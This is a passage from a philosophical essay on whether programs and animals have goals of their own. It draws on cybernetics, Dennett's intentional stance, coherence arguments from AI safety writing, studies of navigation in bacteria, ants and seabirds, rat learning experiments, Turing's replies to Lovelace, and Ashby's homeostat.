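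It is easier to inspect the internal workings of a program than those of a cat. A typical chess program contains an exact description of checkmate, so checkmate is its goal even in the games it loses. The corridor program is a less clear case, because it stores an estimate of how many points each move will bring but no description of the food or of what square D is like.

### Serving a purpose and having one

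In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the philosopher Hans Jonas accused its founders of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves a navy's purpose of sinking ships, but it does not follow that the torpedo has a purpose of its own. A hammer serves a purpose too, and a torpedo differs only in doing more of the work without help. Jonas thought that sensing and steering were not enough to give something a purpose of its own, because an animal also cares how things turn out, and he traced this to its need to keep itself alive.

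Defenders of the feedback account have a reasonable answer to part of this. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a machine's goal can differ from the one its designer intended, and a weapon might reliably pursue the wrong targets. If the loudest engine nearby belongs to the submarine that fired it, our simple torpedo will turn round and head for the submarine. The purpose it serves has not changed, so the end it steers towards must be different from that purpose, and we can discover that end by studying the torpedo. But Jonas could grant this and say that the torpedo has nothing at stake in hitting either the submarine or the intended target. The feedback account explains how something can steer towards an end of its own, but not how that end could matter to it.

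The systems theorists Russell Ackoff and Fred Emery drew a different set of distinctions in *On Purposeful Systems* (1972), based on how much a system chooses:

- A *goal-seeking* system varies its responses to circumstances until it produces one particular outcome. The torpedo is an example.
- A *purposive* system pursues several goals that have something in common, but circumstances settle which one it pursues. A computer might play either draughts or noughts and crosses, depending on what its user selects, and try to win in both cases.
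- A *purposeful* system can choose different goals as well as different means, even in unchanged circumstances. A person with two identical free afternoons may garden on one and read on the other.

Ackoff and Emery use "goal-seeking" for something much weaker than the goal-seeking view requires. That view requires purposeful systems, since only they select their ends. It probably also requires something more, because a program that picked at random from a list of ten goals would choose different ends in the same circumstances, but would still be choosing from a list somebody had written. The agents on the simulated island come closer, because they all started from the same one-word prompt and invented projects that nobody had written down. Watching them choose would not show whether their training had in effect supplied a list, because that depends on their history.

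### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, whose idea Sutton borrowed, suggested asking when it is useful to describe a system as having goals, rather than which systems have them. We can predict what a chess computer will do from the electrical state of its circuits (the *physical stance*) or from how its program is meant to work (the *design stance*). We can also assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and work out what it ought to play (the *intentional stance*). Against a strong program, only the intentional stance is practical during a game.

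On Dung's reading of Dennett in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), a system has goals in a minimal sense if attributing them helps us to predict, understand or control what it does. Attributing goals helps because the behaviour contains a real pattern that would exist even if nobody observed it, so goals are not only in the mind of whoever is making the prediction. On this account, all living things and many AI systems have goals. A pocket calculator does not, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining, and saying that it wants to get the sum right adds nothing.

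Dung also describes a more demanding kind of goal-directedness, in which a system represents possible outcomes, how valuable they are and which actions lead to them. Psychologists reserve the term "goal-directed" for this kind of control. If a system has only learned which actions usually bring reward, they call its control habitual. They can test which kind a rat is using by making a food unpleasant and seeing whether the rat keeps working for it. By this standard, the corridor program is habitual because it has only a value for each move. Other programs do calculate the value of outcomes, so the distinction does not separate animals from machines.

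### Three settings in biology

Okasha distinguishes three settings in which biologists attribute goals, and he reaches a different conclusion about each.

The first is the debate about feedback and persistence. Okasha doubts that the things grouped together in it form a natural kind, a category that exists in nature independently of our interests. Understanding how a tadpole turns into a frog doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, so perhaps these cases have little in common except how we react to them. He thinks the best hope of showing otherwise is to find that goal-directed processes all involve some inner representation of their goal.

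The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed instead that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it, and he allowed that learning can change some of these programs. If Mayr was right, an animal's behaviour is goal-directed because it is programmed, which would be awkward for anyone who contrasts animals with programs. But Okasha argues that the genome is not a fixed set of instructions, because what genes do often depends on their surroundings, and that "program" is at best a metaphor. An opponent of the goal-seeking view therefore shouldn't rely on Mayr's proposal.

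In the study of animal minds, "goal-directed" has the narrower meaning of behaviour that comes from something like beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks that some animals probably act this way. Others only appear to. Portia spiders, for example, take long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and seem to inspect the terrain before setting off. Experiments indicate that they follow a simple rule about the horizontal lines in their field of vision rather than planning a route.

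The last setting is evolutionary explanation, where biologists may say that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold. Here "want" describes what the behaviour is good for, not what goes on in the swallow. Okasha defends this usage as long as an animal's traits all contribute to its survival and reproduction. His counterexample is an ant infected with a parasite called the liver fluke, which climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, so a biologist who assumed that everything the ant does serves a single goal would misunderstand it.

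Passing on its genes is an animal's goal only in the evolutionary sense. A fox need not represent that goal or use it to guide its behaviour, so the goal cannot show that the fox's own goals were settled before it set out. This helps defend premise 1 of the goal-seeking argument against the objection that an animal's top-level goal, passing on its genes, never changes.

### Does everything maximise something?

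A utility function scores every possible course of events. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can give the top score to whatever the agent actually does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has emphasised this point, which others had made before him. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates it with a creature that just twitches. The creature perfectly maximises the function that ranks those exact twitches above everything else. The earlier reward of +1 for every action that matches a given policy works the same way.

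Shah was responding to the argument that a very capable AI would have consistent preferences, would therefore act as if it were maximising a utility function, and so would pursue goals. AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that this kind of consistency rules out no behaviour, so it cannot by itself imply that a system is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this but adds that, although we can describe anything as a maximiser, doing so is only sometimes a good idea. When it is, the behaviour will at least look goal-directed to us.

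Shah suggests that attributing a goal to a system should help us predict what it will do in new circumstances. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* he compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second keeps making lines and loses. "It is trying to win" describes only the first program well, but we could not have known this from their ordinary games.

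The trained corridor program would behave like the lookup table at first. If somebody moved the food from D to A and started the animal at B, the animal would keep walking right until enough losses had lowered the program's estimates, and then it would turn round. Whether we say that the program is seeking the food may depend on how long we give it to relearn.

*Folk-Psychological Explanations* reaches a similar condition by a different argument. It accepts talk of thoughts and wants when the pattern they describe covers a great many different mechanisms, and rejects it when a single mechanism accounts for the whole pattern. A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems to want the fly, but if one reflex explains every strike, we lose nothing by describing the reflex instead. Both conditions allow for borderline cases, and both exclude the twitching creature, because we can find out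 what "maximises" its function only by watching it twitch.

### Frames and facts

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on choices the observer has to make first. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

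What counts as the source of an action depends on which variables we include in our account of its causes. When someone uses a stick to feel their way, for example, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. We need a further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless, and there are several to choose from. A fixed rule such as "heat when cold" never changes, but its output varies with its input, so observers will disagree about whether it is adaptive.

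Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave an exact definition of a frame, and a proof, for later work. Their examples show convincingly that an observer has to choose a frame, but their stronger claim that the choice is arbitrary is less convincing. Treating the working thermostat as if it had a goal lets us predict what will happen when somebody opens a window, while treating the broken one that way adds nothing to what we already know about it. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as one possible way to select a frame.

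A realist about goals would object to this approach. Tugby, writing the year before, holds that patterns of behaviour are evidence that a system has a goal but do not constitute having one. He compares goals to powers. A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, so its solubility is a real property directed at something that may never happen. Tugby thinks that in many cases a system is directed at its goal because of powers like this, which do not reduce to anything more basic. This accounts for the cat, whose powers are the same whether or not there is a mouse. It also means that if two observers disagree about a thermostat's goal, at least one of them is wrong.

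Powers are no easier to observe than goals, which is a difficulty for Tugby. To find out which powers a machine has, we would have to put it in different situations and see what it did, much as Nagel and Shah recommend. On Dung's position, the pattern in the behaviour is objective and observers can be wrong about it. This gives the realist most of what matters without having to settle whether anything irreducible lies behind the pattern.

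Whether a goal is inside or outside a system depends on the observer's frame. Legg and Hutter put the reward in the environment for convenience, but it could be put elsewhere. If we draw the boundary of the corridor program to include the lines of code that award the 10 points, the goal comes from within the program, even though nothing about the program has changed. A defender of premise 3, that rules alone cannot supply goals that nobody put in, should therefore argue that a person wrote those lines, which is true wherever we draw the boundary, rather than rely on whether the goal is inside or outside the system.

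## How animals find their way

Premise 1 of the goal-seeking argument is that animals find some of their goals along the way. Biologists have tracked many animals closely enough to test this. The premise depends on whether the animals form goals or only find routes and targets.

### Bacteria that run and tumble

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating about six thin filaments. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes two kinds of movement. When the filaments turn counterclockwise, they work as a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path, called a run, for about a second on average. When they turn clockwise, they pull independently and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then runs again in a more or less random direction. The cell cannot steer towards food, but it can change how long each run lasts.

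A toy example with invented numbers shows why that is enough. A cell moves along a line, one square per step, and food increases to the right. After each step, the cell tumbles with probability 0.1 if the food has increased and 0.5 if it has decreased. After a tumble, it is equally likely to go left or right.

If the chance of tumbling after each step is p, a run lasts 1/p steps on average. Runs to the right average 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 steps, and runs to the left average 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. One average run in each direction takes 12 steps and moves the cell 8 squares to the right. The cell therefore drifts right by an average of two-thirds of a square per step, without having a map or ever choosing a direction.

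Real bacteria are less efficient than the toy cell. According to *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium*, earlier studies found that runs towards an attractive chemical lasted about 1.5 times as long as runs away from it. With that ratio, the toy cell would gain only a fifth of a square per step. Real cells lengthen the runs that take them towards food but leave the others about as long as they would be with no food gradient, which is why Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist".

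The cell judges its direction by comparing the food it met in the past second with the food it met in the three seconds before that. Comparing the food at its front and back would not work, because a moving cell always absorbs more molecules at the front, so every direction would seem good. Berg describes a simulation that uses this rule, along with small random knocks from the surrounding water. A hundred simulated cells, each followed for ten minutes, drifted towards the food at about 8 per cent of their swimming speed. *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* describes the measured behaviour of a single bacterial motor as a stochastic "algorithm", one that involves chance.

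A bacterium doing this is finding a target, because more of the chemical counts as better from the start. Yet Berg says the simulated tracks look like those of a bloodhound sniffing about, picking up a scent and then racing after it. Someone watching might easily think the cell had found a purpose along the way, although it follows the same rule throughout.

### Desert ants

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on North African salt pans that have almost no landmarks. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports foraging trips of up to 1,200 metres, after which the ant heads straight back to its nest. It does this by path integration, keeping a running record of its direction and distance from where it started.

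Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. After the first stretch, home is 30 metres west. After the second, it is 30 metres west and 40 metres south, or √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres in a straight line. A real ant's path twists, so the ant must constantly update this "home vector". It gets its direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and its distance from counting its strides and from the apparent movement of the ground.

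Desert ants find their way home using a simple approximation to the full calculation a human navigator would do. Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, inferred this partly from small but systematic errors in the direction the ants headed home after their outward routes were manipulated. These errors are good evidence for a particular rule, since a different rule would produce different errors.

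The ant's destination is its nest, so path integration is a way of finding a route. Small errors can still leave the ant some way from the entrance, a tiny hole in the ground. It then has to search, which is closer to finding a target, and it walks in loops around the place where the nest should be. *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations* reproduces these searches with little more than these two elements.

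Ants can also change their destination. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) trained ants to visit two feeders, A and B. Each feeder was in its own metal channel, which hid the surrounding landscape but left a strip of sky visible. The feeders were 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest, in directions 45 degrees apart. The researchers then removed the food from A and opened a new channel that ran past A in both directions, one of them towards B. Of 60 ants, 40 first searched on B's side. Among ants that had visited only A, eight went left and nine went right.

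The ants seem to have relied on stored vectors. A narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day, and the searches peaked closer to where the distorted compass would have put B than to B's true position. Voegeli and colleagues suggest that an ant stores a weighted vector for each feeder. As the ant fails to find food at A, the weight of A's vector falls below that of B's, and the ant walks until its running record matches B's vector. On this explanation, a rule determines the ant's destination as well as its route, but the destination can only be a place where the ant has already eaten.

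### The digger wasp and the ant at its own front door

Voegeli and colleagues also write that an ant that experimenters carry from a feeder to its nest entrance doesn't go in, even though it can smell the nest and its nestmates are rushing in and out. Instead, it runs off in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder. Its path integrator returns to zero only after it has been inside the nest.

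Fabre's digger wasp (genus *Sphex*), which re-inspected her burrow forty times, is a more famous example of this kind of rigidity but a less reliable one. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the version of the story known to computer scientists came from an engineer who left out another colony, where a wasp soon gave up the routine. The philosopher Fred Keijzer titled his article on the subject *The Sphex story: How the cognitive sciences kept repeating an old and questionable anecdote*. The wasp in the famous version may not have been typical, so the story is poor evidence that insects in general are this rigid.

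The wasp that gave up is not clear evidence against rules either. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that she may have followed a higher-level rule to try skipping a step when a routine keeps failing. The end was the same in both colonies, a cricket in the burrow, and the more flexible wasp only found another way to reach it. Some animal behaviour therefore follows rules, and the ant is the better example because experimenters can reproduce its mistake.

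### What a shearwater knows when it starts for home

Manx shearwaters are seabirds that weigh about 400 grams and often travel hundreds of kilometres from their colony to feed. They do not fly over land on these trips, so a bird returning from beyond an island or a peninsula has to go round it. Padget, Stanley and colleagues (2019), in *Shearwaters know the direction and distance home*, used these detours to find out what the birds know when they start back. The team analysed GPS tracks from 707 foraging trips by 359 birds from five island colonies. The straight line home ran over open sea on 370 trips and crossed land on the other 337.

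A bird that remembered the coastline should set off along the shortest route over water, while one that knew only where home was should head straight for it and deal with the land once it reached the coast. The table shows how far the birds' average starting heading was from each of these routes.

| Trips | Difference from the straight line home | Difference from the shortest route over water |
|---|---|---|
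| Open sea all the way (370) | 0.8° | same route |
| Land in the way (337) | 2.6° | 8.2° |
| Land in the way and a detour of more than 5 per cent (79) | 1.0° | 9.8° |

Individual birds varied more than these averages suggest, but on the whole they headed for home as if the land were not there.

The timing of the shearwaters' return supports the same conclusion. They reach the colony shortly after dusk, when gulls are less of a danger, and birds with further to go started back earlier in the day. The straight-line distance to the colony predicted their departure time better than the distance they would actually have to fly. The difference was modest across all the trips with land in the way, and clearer among the 79 with longer detours. Birds that faced a long detour tended to leave themselves too little time.

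Path integration alone cannot explain this. Its errors build up with every turn, so birds should have been less accurate after long and winding trips. Padget and colleagues found no such decline, and birds further from home were slightly more accurate. They think the birds compare local conditions with those they have learned near the colony. For example, if the sea gets colder to the north and one smell gets stronger to the west, a bird that finds colder water and a stronger smell than at home could work out that home lies to the south-east, and roughly how far. The study does not identify the cues the birds actually use.

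At the start of its journey home, a shearwater knows the direction and distance of its colony but apparently not what lies in between. It finds part of its route as it goes, but its destination is fixed. The outward journey, when the bird decides where to feed, would be more relevant to premise 1, but Padget and colleagues analysed what the birds knew on the way back.

### Cognitive maps or wayfinding

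The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948. It usually means a mental representation of where landmarks are relative to one another, regardless of where the animal is. M. R. O'Connor explains in Nautilus that the neuroscientist John O'Keefe later found support for the idea by accident, when an electrode he meant to put in another part of a rat's brain went into the hippocampus. There it recorded a cell that seemed to fire according to where the rat was. Researchers have since found cells that respond to the direction of an animal's head or to nearby borders.

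van Woerkum (2023), in *Animal navigation without mental representation*, doubts that animals need such maps, but he describes some of the best behavioural evidence for them. Researchers put Egyptian fruit bats in a cloth bag, took them 44 kilometres outside their normal range and released them in a large crater. The bats had not flown there, so path integration could not help them, and they had no familiar route to follow. They were disoriented at first, but then flew to their home cave or to a familiar feeding site. The philosopher Michael Rescorla concludes that the bats have a large-scale representation of where landmarks are.

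James Gibson, a psychologist who studied perception, thought that animals find their way without consulting an inner map. He called what an animal can see from one area a *vista*. When the animal goes round a corner or over a hill, one vista gradually gives way to another, a change he called a *transition*. If the animal turns back, the change reverses. By moving about, it learns which vista leads to which. Gibson objected to the idea of an inner map by asking, "who is the internal perceiver to look at the map?" A route-planning program uses a stored map without an internal perceiver, which weakens this objection.

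An experiment by the psychologist Harry Heft gives Gibson better support. Heft filmed a drive of just under a mile, with nine turns, through a neighbourhood in Ohio. Some people watched only the vistas and others only the transitions, and then all of them tried to find their way along the real route. Those who had seen the transitions did better. O'Connor reports that they even did better than people who had watched the whole film, while van Woerkum reports that they did slightly worse than that group. In later experiments, people did worse with still pictures of the transitions than with moving film. People can therefore learn a route as a sequence that unfolds over time, but they may also have a map.

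The two accounts can be hard to tell apart in practice. Woods, Araújo and Davids (2024), in *On finding one's way*, quote Gibson as saying that someone who has explored a place enough perceives its hidden and visible parts as one environment. He describes this as less like having a bird's-eye view than like "being everywhere at once". Such a person could presumably take a new shortcut, which a cognitive map is also supposed to allow. Woods and colleagues want researchers to study people moving through real places, because a computer task that carries them passively from junction to junction leaves out the movement that Gibson's account depends on.

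Van Woerkum extends Gibson's approach to albatrosses, which cross hundreds of kilometres of ocean. One smell they use is that of dimethyl sulphide, a chemical that forms when tiny animals graze on plankton. The smell is stronger above underwater mountains, which push nutrients towards the surface and so help plankton grow. An albatross flying over such a mountain would notice the smell hold steady, rise, stay strong and then fade. Van Woerkum proposes that the bird learns sequences of such changes that lead to food, without representing where the food is. On his account, animals can "gradually determine their destination as they go along".

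The smells do vary with the seabed over thousands of square kilometres, so the ocean has enough structure for birds to navigate in the way van Woerkum describes, but this doesn't show that they do. Gabrielle Nevitt, whose research on these smells he uses, has speculated that albatrosses build a map of the ocean's features. The shearwaters are also hard to reconcile with van Woerkum's claim that animals never need to calculate the direction and distance of their destination before they go. They start in the right direction and allow more time for longer journeys, so they seem to have both kinds of information when they leave. They may not calculate it in the way he has in mind, but a learned sequence of smells doesn't easily explain how they have it.

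The map account has problems too. Researchers have usually taken a new shortcut between two familiar places as the sign of a cognitive map, but Voegeli and colleagues argue that their ants took such a shortcut using only stored vectors. Human experts don't always navigate by something like a map. In *Wayfinding across ocean and tundra*, Fernandez-Velasco and Spiers (2024) describe how the Evenki, reindeer herders in Siberia, hunt between two rivers and then use the rivers to get back to camp, so they don't have to track their position in two dimensions. The evidence suggests that different animals, and different people, use different methods.

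This dispute matters less for premise 1 than it might seem, because an albatross that chooses its destination on the way is still looking for food. It is finding a target, whether or not its brain represents the place where it ends up.

### Exploring a maze for nothing

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 junctions, each with one blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. The researchers counted how often each rat entered a blind alley.

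The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never did improved only a little. Until day 11, the third group did about as badly as the rats that never found food. On day 12, after a single meal at the end of the maze, their errors dropped to about the level of the rats that had always found food. They must have learned a good deal about the maze while there was no food in it, but they showed it only when they had a reason to hurry. Psychologists call this latent learning.

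The corridor program could not do this, because it needed several rewarded runs before its estimates improved all the way back to the start. But a program that recorded which square led to which could learn the layout without any reward, then use that record to plan the whole route once it found the food. Latent learning is therefore evidence against rules in which reward strengthens individual moves, but not against rules in general.

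It is less clear what the rats were doing during those first ten days. Since they were hungry, they may have been looking for food that wasn't there, like the cat at the empty mousehole, in which case they already had a target. They may have been trying to get out, and later critics suggested that leaving the maze was itself a reward. Or they may have been exploring for its own sake. If so, they came closer to forming goals than homing ants do, because no fixed need determined which alleys they explored. A sceptic can answer that evolution gave them curiosity as a permanent goal, and engineers have given machines something similar.

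### When needs change

An animal may also stop wanting something it was working for. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats ill after they ate the lever food and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats were returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those that had been ill after the lever food pressed less than the others.

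No food arrived during this test, so the rats could not have learned at the lever that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They must have combined two separate facts, that pressing brings this food and that this food is no longer worth having. The rats passed the devaluation test, so their pressing was goal-directed and not a habit. Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing after the food was devalued, although later experiments have not always reproduced this. An action can therefore start out goal-directed and become a habit.

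Another experiment, which Bernard Balleine published in 1992, comes closer to Dreyfus's claim that we discover what we need by finding what satisfies it. Balleine trained rats to work for a food when they were not hungry, then tested them when they were. Hunger made them work harder only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. The other rats needed food but did not yet treat this one as a way to meet that need. This seems to be the best animal evidence for something like Dreyfus's "creative discovery", but it is modest, since the rats learned which food relieves hunger and did not acquire a new kind of need.

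Needs also affect where animals go. The displaced fruit bats flew to the cave or to a feeding site depending on whether they were hungry. Even some bacteria respond to more than the presence of a chemical. The microbiologist Julius Adler argued in 1969 that *E. coli* approaches chemicals because of how they affect its sensors, whether or not it can use them. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews evidence that other bacteria work differently. *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its food but are useless to it. If researchers block its ability to use one food, that food stops attracting it, but others still do. If it already has another food it can use, the attractants researchers have tested no longer attract it.

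This bacterium is attracted to different things depending on the state of its chemistry, which sounds much like a goal that arises from need. Yet Egbert and colleagues reproduced several of these patterns with a simple simulated cell. The more of a certain molecule its metabolism produces, the more likely the cell is to tumble. It mostly tumbles on the spot when its metabolism is going well and swims away when it is going badly. The researchers don't program a list of attractive chemicals into the cell, but they do write the equations for its metabolism and the rule that connects it to tumbling.

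### How much of premise 1 survives

Homing ants cannot refute premise 1, but ants and bacteria show that an easy argument for it fails. An animal can wander, change course repeatedly and end up somewhere good for it while following a rule that can be written in a few lines. The fox that came across some plums may have been doing something much cleverer, but its wandering is not evidence of that.

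Premise 1 is true if "goals" means the particular things an animal is after at a given moment. A rat can learn that a food is worth working for when it is hungry, and later that the same food is not worth having. Nobody could have listed its aims correctly before it had those experiences. We also cannot assume that the rat wanted to stay alive all along, because survival, like passing on its genes, need not be a goal that guides what it does.

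The evidence is much weaker if "goals" means what counts as success. The rats' preferences changed because some foods relieved hunger and others made them ill, but relief and illness already mattered to them before the experiment. The rats in the maze are a better case, because they learned about the maze before they received any reward there. But the experiment measured what they had learned, so it cannot show whether they were forming goals, looking for food or trying to leave.

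Even where premise 1 holds, it does not necessarily support premise 3, that rules alone cannot supply goals that nobody put in. A program with a stored map could reproduce latent learning, and one that looked up the current value of each food would pass the devaluation test. None of these experiments shows an animal deciding for itself what counts as success in a way that no set of rules could reproduce, which is what the goal-seeking view requires.

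## What a programmed rule does and does not fix

Premise 2 of the goal-seeking argument is that an algorithm does only what its rules determine. Ada Lovelace said something similar in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

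### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Alan Turing (1950) answered Ada Lovelace in the paper that introduced the Turing test. One of his replies was that machines often surprised him, because he guessed carelessly what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The reply about surprise is not very strong. A long multiplication can surprise someone who guessed the answer badly, but nobody would say the calculator had originated anything.

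Turing's account of a learning machine is a better reply. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He noticed that this seems paradoxical, because a program's rules should completely describe how the machine will react, whatever happens to it, so it is unclear how learning could change them. He answered that those rules stay the same, and learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it fixes how legislators make laws but not most of the laws they make.

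The corridor program works this way, since its estimates change from run to run but its instruction for revising them does not.

Premise 2 can therefore mean two things. It may mean that the instructions, the starting state and all the program's input, including any random numbers, together determine the outcome, which is true of ordinary programs. Or it may mean that the instructions determine the outcome by themselves, which is false of any program whose behaviour depends on its input. Only the second meaning supports premise 3, that rules alone cannot supply goals that nobody put in.

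A rule can also determine an outcome without anyone knowing what it will be. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer. Given any sixteen-figure number, it answered with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

None of this shows that a program can form a goal. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher or meets some other criterion, so his child machine would be looking for a way to meet an existing goal. He thought the machine might also work out some imperatives of its own, such as not using a slow method when it knows a quicker one. That new rule would only help the machine do what it was already doing.

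### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing also discussed an argument that people are not machines. It begins with the claim that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every conceivable situation. We might have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear at once. We could add a rule to stop in that case, but this might cause some other difficulty later. Turing agreed with all of this. The argument then says that people would be machines if they lived by a definite set of rules, and that since they do not, they are not machines. This is a mistake in logic, like concluding that a whale is not a mammal because all dogs are mammals and a whale is not a dog.

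Turing suspected that the argument seems convincing because it confuses two kinds of rule. *Rules of conduct* are instructions that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". *Laws of behaviour* are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Something whose behaviour follows complete laws of this second kind would be a machine of some sort, and the faulty traffic light gives no reason to think that people lack such laws. Dreyfus replied that these would be laws of physics, which don't show that human thinking follows rules a programmer could write down. That is fair, but a machine might still do what people do by following other rules.

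Turing's distinction between laws of behaviour and rules of conduct is useful for programs too. The corridor program's instructions are like laws of behaviour, since they produce everything the simulated animal does. "Go right" is more like a rule of conduct, and it isn't among the instructions. Finding no rule for a behaviour in a program's code therefore doesn't show that the program will never behave that way.

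### The signpost

Another objection is that a rule cannot apply itself. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a rule to a signpost in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A hiker has to know whether to walk the way the sign points or the opposite way. We could put up a second sign to explain the first, but the hiker could misread that too, and so on without end. In another of his examples, a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, believing that he is continuing in the same way. The teacher's earlier examples fit the pupil's understanding of the rule as well as they fit the teacher's.

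Wittgenstein thought that people can follow rules. He thought there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that this depends on training and shared customs. Dreyfus drew on this in his case against AI. If rules work only against a background of human practice that is not itself a set of rules, then a machine that has only rules seems to lack something it needs.

The obvious reply is that a machine doesn't interpret its rules. When a processor carries out an instruction to add 2, voltages in one part of the chip change voltages in another. Unlike the signpost, which somebody has to read, the stored instruction causes what happens next. The processor doesn't have to work out what the instruction means, so the regress never starts.

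A programmed rule explains how a machine can act, but not what makes its action correct. Suppose a counter stores numbers in eight binary digits, so the largest number it can hold is 255. If it holds 254 and adds 2, it shows 0. It has either added incorrectly or correctly carried out a different operation, in which the numbers start again from 0 after 255. The circuits are the same in both cases. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that a machine's physical workings cannot settle questions like this. We need to know what the counter is for, which depends on the people who made it or use it. A defender of the goal-seeking view can accept that instructions cause a machine's actions and still say that the machine has no standard of its own for success and failure.

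### Navigators with and without a plan

In 1964 the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin contrasted European navigators with those of Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia. In his account, a European navigator charts a course before leaving and tries to stay on it. He has to change the plan before he can respond to anything unexpected. The Trukese navigator starts with an objective instead of a plan, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course.

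Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox, opened *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) with this contrast. She had studied people struggling with a photocopier whose help system treated whatever they did as steps in a plan. She argued that everybody, including Europeans with charts, acts more like the Trukese navigator than we tend to think. People use plans to prepare for their actions and to explain them afterwards, but plans do not control what they do from moment to moment.

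If Suchman is right, this counts against one way of designing programs. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, traces that approach to a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, which treated a plan as essentially a computer program. Agre thought that people mostly improvise, continually deciding afresh what to do. But he illustrated this with computer programs, which follow rules without carrying out a plan. One works through the arguments for and against its possible actions at every moment, and saves time by keeping a record of its earlier reasoning. Another, called Pengi, plays a video game. It represents objects by their relation to the player, for example as the bee that is chasing the player, rather than giving each one a fixed identity.

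The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins questioned how deep the contrast between the navigators was. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) and earlier work, which drew partly on Gladwin's later research, he argued that Micronesian navigators also compute. He analysed a technique called *etak*, in which the navigator chooses a reference island to one side of the route, usually too far away to see. The navigator imagines that the canoe stays still while this island moves backwards beneath the points on the horizon where particular stars rise and set.

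Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voyage goes 100 kilometres due east and the reference island lies 50 kilometres north of the halfway point. The island is to the north-east at the start, due north halfway through, and to the north-west at the end. The navigator uses the canoe's speed and the elapsed time to judge how far the island has "moved". When he judges that it is due north, he knows he is halfway. A European navigator would multiply speed by time and mark the distance on a chart. Hutchins concluded that both navigators solve the same problem under the same constraints but represent it differently.

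Hutchins's analysis means that we can't use the Trukese navigator as an example of behaviour that no rules could produce. But a computational description doesn't prove that his mind works like a program, since we can also calculate a planet's path without supposing that the planet calculates. The navigator was never a very good example for the goal-seeking view, because he knows which island he is heading for before he leaves, and only his route is unplanned.

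### Ashby's homeostat

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own settings until it became stable. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing. Each magnet's position controlled the current its unit sent to the others, so when one magnet moved, the rest moved too.

1. Somebody pushes a magnet away from the centre or changes the wiring.
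2. With some settings, the currents bring all the magnets back. With others they push the magnets further out, just as a torpedo that corrects too strongly swings more and more widely.
3. If a magnet goes too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moves to the next of 25 positions, which changes how that unit responds to the currents it receives.
4. The switches keep moving until they happen on settings that hold the magnets near the centre, and then they stop.

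Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers, so he had not worked out which combinations would be stable. He could reverse a connection or tie two magnets together, and the homeostat would search for settings that suited the new arrangement. Turing had written to him in 1946, suggesting that he simulate this sort of behaviour on a general-purpose computer instead of building a special machine.

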